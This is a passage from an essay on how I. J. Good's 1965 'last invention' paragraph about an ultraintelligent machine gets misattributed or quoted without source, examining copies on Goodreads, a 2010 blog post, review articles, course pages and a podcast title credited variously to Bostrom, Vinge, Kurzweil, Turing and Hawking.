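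## Copies that credit the wrong person or no one

Of the five, only Bostrom is wrongly credited online with Good's own words. In *Superintelligence*, he names Good and then quotes Good's whole paragraph. Some readers have copied the paragraph without Good's name, and it now appears online under Bostrom's.

Crediting Good's words, or the origin of his idea, to someone else is a misattribution. A quotation is unsourced if it names no work where a reader can check the words, even if it correctly names Good. This is a lesser fault than misattribution, and a copy can have either one without the other. For example, the copies that credit Bostrom are misattributed, but they name a real book that contains the words.

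### Good's paragraph as a Bostrom quotation

On Goodreads, a website where people rate books and collect lines from them, Good's paragraph is second of the 162 quotations listed on the page *Superintelligence Quotes*. It is complete from the definition to the proviso. The heading credits the book to Nick Bostrom, and the line below the paragraph repeats the book's title. Good's name does not appear anywhere among the 30 quotations shown. The page is undated, and this is how it looked in May 2026.

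In Goodreads' defense, this is a list of quotations from a book, and the paragraph is in the book, but most people who look up a quotation want to know who wrote it. That defense doesn't apply to Goodreads' *Master's Quotes*, a list belonging to a member called Master Walker, which in April 2026 contained only this paragraph. "Nick Bostrom" appears directly above Good's words and again below them. Members can save quotations from the site to their own lists, so this is probably the same mistake repeated on a second list.

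Both copies are more accurate in their wording than those of Chalmers and Kurzweil, who credited Good but dropped the proviso.

### How the credit gets lost

Good can lose the credit without anyone believing that Bostrom wrote the paragraph:

1. Bostrom introduces Good in his own text and prints Good's words below as a separate block.
2. A reader likes the block and copies it without the introduction.
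3. The reader posts it under the book's title, and the website adds the name of the book's author.

A reader on Bookmate, an e-book service, avoided this by starting the same passage two sentences earlier. The extract therefore includes the attribution to the mathematician I. J. Good and the date, 1965. It also keeps Bostrom's remark that Good "might have been the first" to set out the essentials of the idea, and it ends with a stray "10", the number of Bostrom's endnote.

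Good's name can also be lost without a quotation site being involved. One reader's notes on Bostrom's book, which give 1 November 2016 as the date of reading, are headed "By: Nick Bostrom" and open with Good's passage, without quotation marks or any mention of Good. The notes follow the book's section headings, so the reader presumably copied the passage from the book and not from Goodreads. The reader may have known that Good wrote it, but visitors to the website can't tell that from the notes.

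The same notes do credit other people by name, including the computer scientists John McCarthy, Donald Knuth and Nils Nilsson. Bostrom names McCarthy and Knuth in the sentences that report their views. He names Nilsson in the sentence just before Nilsson's forecast, and the reader copied that sentence too. The Knuth remark is also on Goodreads, directly below Good's paragraph. It begins "The computer scientist Donald Knuth was struck that", so anyone who copies the whole sentence also copies Knuth's name.

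Readers who copy a quotation also tend to keep a name printed *after* it. Goodreads' *The Singularity is Near Quotes* shows the first 30 of 169 quotations from Kurzweil's 2005 book. Arthur Schopenhauer, George Bernard Shaw and Carl Sagan are all still credited there, since Kurzweil puts their names at the end of their quotations. Good's paragraph is not among the 30, but Kurzweil prints it in the same style, so a reader who copied it would probably copy Good's name too.

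Kurzweil's readers do make the mistake elsewhere. The same list includes the philosopher John Searle's remark that consciousness is a biological process like digestion, but omits his name. The copied remark ends with a leftover quotation mark and semicolon, apparently from the sentence in which Kurzweil quoted him.

Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, correctly credits the paragraph to Good, dates it to 1965, and keeps the proviso. It also has an ellipsis after "left far behind", where Good cited his own earlier work. The Bookmate extract has no ellipsis there, although Kaufman's copy does, so the reviewer may have used Good's paper instead of Bostrom's book.

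### A blog post from 2010

The World of Weird Things post *the last invention we would ever need…*, from 24 August 2010, is harder to judge. The blogger writes that, "as said by philosopher and futurist Nick Bostrom", a hyper-intelligent machine "would be the final invention we would ever need". The post does not mention Good.

Bostrom had said almost exactly that. His 2003 paper has the sentence with "may be", and his 2009 essay has a firmer version. The blogger is therefore right to credit Bostrom with saying it, but Good had published the idea 38 years before Bostrom's paper. Calling the post a misattribution would be a bit harsh, because the blogger never says that Bostrom thought of it first, but a reader who has no other source will probably assume he did.

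The blogger also extends Bostrom's claim, which was only about inventing. The sentence that begins with Bostrom's name goes on to say that people would no longer need to put effort into "anything", because the machines would take care of everything. A reader cannot tell which part of this is Bostrom's view.

The blogger worries that once a machine has upgraded itself for long enough, even the people who built it will be unable to explain how it works. Good's full sentence would have been useful to the blogger, because in its proviso Good at least suggests asking the machine.

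### Turing, Vinge, Kurzweil and Hawking

Searches up to early December 2026 found no page that credits Turing, Vinge, Kurzweil or Hawking with Good's sentence. Such misattributions may exist, especially in images or videos, which text searches often miss. Still, anyone who says the sentence commonly circulates under one of these names should be able to give an example.

*Will AI kill us all* (2026), a paper from October, misattributes the *idea* to Vinge. It places the "true origin" of the warning about human extinction in an essay he wrote in 1983, and describes the mechanism as AI that improves its own design, faster and faster, until there is "a runaway intelligence explosion". Good had already raised both the mechanism and the possible extermination of the human race in a 1958 lecture, and "intelligence explosion" is Good's term. Vinge himself quoted Good in 1993.

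Crediting Vinge with the *singularity* is more reasonable. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes Good's paragraph with the date 1965 and then says that many people credit the technological singularity to Vinge. Vinge popularized the term, though he traced it to von Neumann. In the extract on Gizmodo, Barrat instead calls Good's paragraph the first of three definitions of the Singularity, while admitting that Good never used the term. Readers who treat "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as the same thing could easily credit both to whichever man they have heard of.

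Writers often mention Turing alongside Good's words, presumably because readers know Turing but not Good. Bostrom introduces Good as chief statistician in Turing's codebreaking team. PauseAI describes him as "Cryptologist at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing", and *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) says he was Turing's research assistant. Someone retelling the line from memory might then remember only the famous name and credit Turing, but there is no documented case of this.

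A website of Kurzweil's writings could lead someone to credit him with Good's sentence. It reproduces Vinge's 1993 essay, which quotes Good, under the title *What is the Singularity?*, so a reader could mistakenly credit either Vinge or Kurzweil. But the page has a short biography of Vinge at the top, and "I. J. Good wrote" comes just before the quotation. The page also has a typing error, "any any man however clever", which would help identify careless copies. None of the copies discussed in this section has the doubled word, so there is no sign that any of them came from there.

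*Data Science at the Singularity* also cites Good by way of Kurzweil, and it credits Good correctly. It says that Kurzweil was "yielding priority" to Good, and gives the title and year of Good's paper.

Hawking's sentence about AI as the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last, only sounds similar to Good's. On 5 May 2014, TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* paraphrased it as a warning that AI "could be the last thing humans ever do", which is closer in rhythm to Good's "the last invention that man need ever make". Later that year Hawking told the BBC, in a line that Walsh quotes, that AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", which restates the intelligence explosion. Someone who half remembered all this might well attribute Good's sentence to Hawking, but there is no known case of it.

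TED's website credits the "biggest event" sentence to Stephen Hawking alone, although he was one of four authors. The quotation also ends before the "unless" clause, so it loses its condition, as Good's did. TED names The Independent as the source, so a reader who checks can find the rest.

### Good's name without a source

QuoteProject, an undated quotation site, prints the paragraph with Good's name but no title or year, and stops before the proviso. A section below on the quotation's meaning explains that the machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, but doesn't mention control. The site recommends the quotation for technology conferences, "to highlight the transformative potential of AI". A reader who had the paper's title could discover in a few minutes that Good attached a condition.

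PauseAI also leaves out the title and year, although on the same page it gives both for a quotation from Samuel Butler. Its copy does include the proviso. Naming the source and quoting the whole sentence turn out to be quite separate habits:

| Copy | Names Good | Title or year | Proviso |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteProject | yes | neither | missing |
| PauseAI | yes | neither | present |
| Walsh | yes | year | missing |
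| *Data Science at the Singularity* | yes | both | missing |
| Scientific American | yes | year | present |
| Goodreads | no | title of Bostrom's book | present |

A source is useful even when the quotation is incomplete, because readers can use it to find what was left out. Walsh's readers can look up the 1965 paper. Someone who starts from Goodreads can also trace the quotation to Good by finding the paragraph in Bostrom's book and reading the lines above it, but has no particular reason to try.

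### Quoting Good from Barrat's book

The Roanoke College course page, from spring 2017, credits the "last invention" sentence to Good, names the 1965 paper, and adds that the words come from Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. This is an honest way to cite a paper secondhand. The page's quotation lacks Good's proviso, and because the page names Barrat's book, readers know which copy to suspect for the omission.

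The page makes worse errors with other quotations. It credits Barrat with Vinge's remark that Good "has captured the essence of the runaway", and with two lines from Good's own 1998 note, one on extinction and one on international competition. Neither line is the "last invention" sentence. Good wrote the note in the third person, so his "he thinks" looks like Barrat describing him, and the page has "[Good] thinks" instead.

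### The phrase as a title

Many people now encounter "last invention" as a title, without the rest of Good's sentence. *The Last Invention*, a podcast from the company Longview, covers the history of AI and the race to build it. The series description on Podnews calls AI "what may be humanity's last invention" and credits "scientists, mathematicians, and visionaries" with a seventy-year quest to build thinking machines. It does not name Good, who was one of those mathematicians.

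The title isn't a misattribution, because it doesn't credit the phrase to anyone else. It is hardly an unsourced quotation either, since titles rarely come with references and two ordinary words are too few to prove that someone was quoting. Still, the makers of a series on this subject very probably knew where the phrase came from. They may also credit Good in an episode, but we can't tell from the series description.

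Longview's episode list has two episodes dated 2 October 2025. The summary of the second, "The Signal", opens with Turing's 1951 prediction that machines might "take control". Turing did say that, but a listener who relies on the written summaries will come across his name first, under the title *The Last Invention*, and could reasonably guess that the title was his too.
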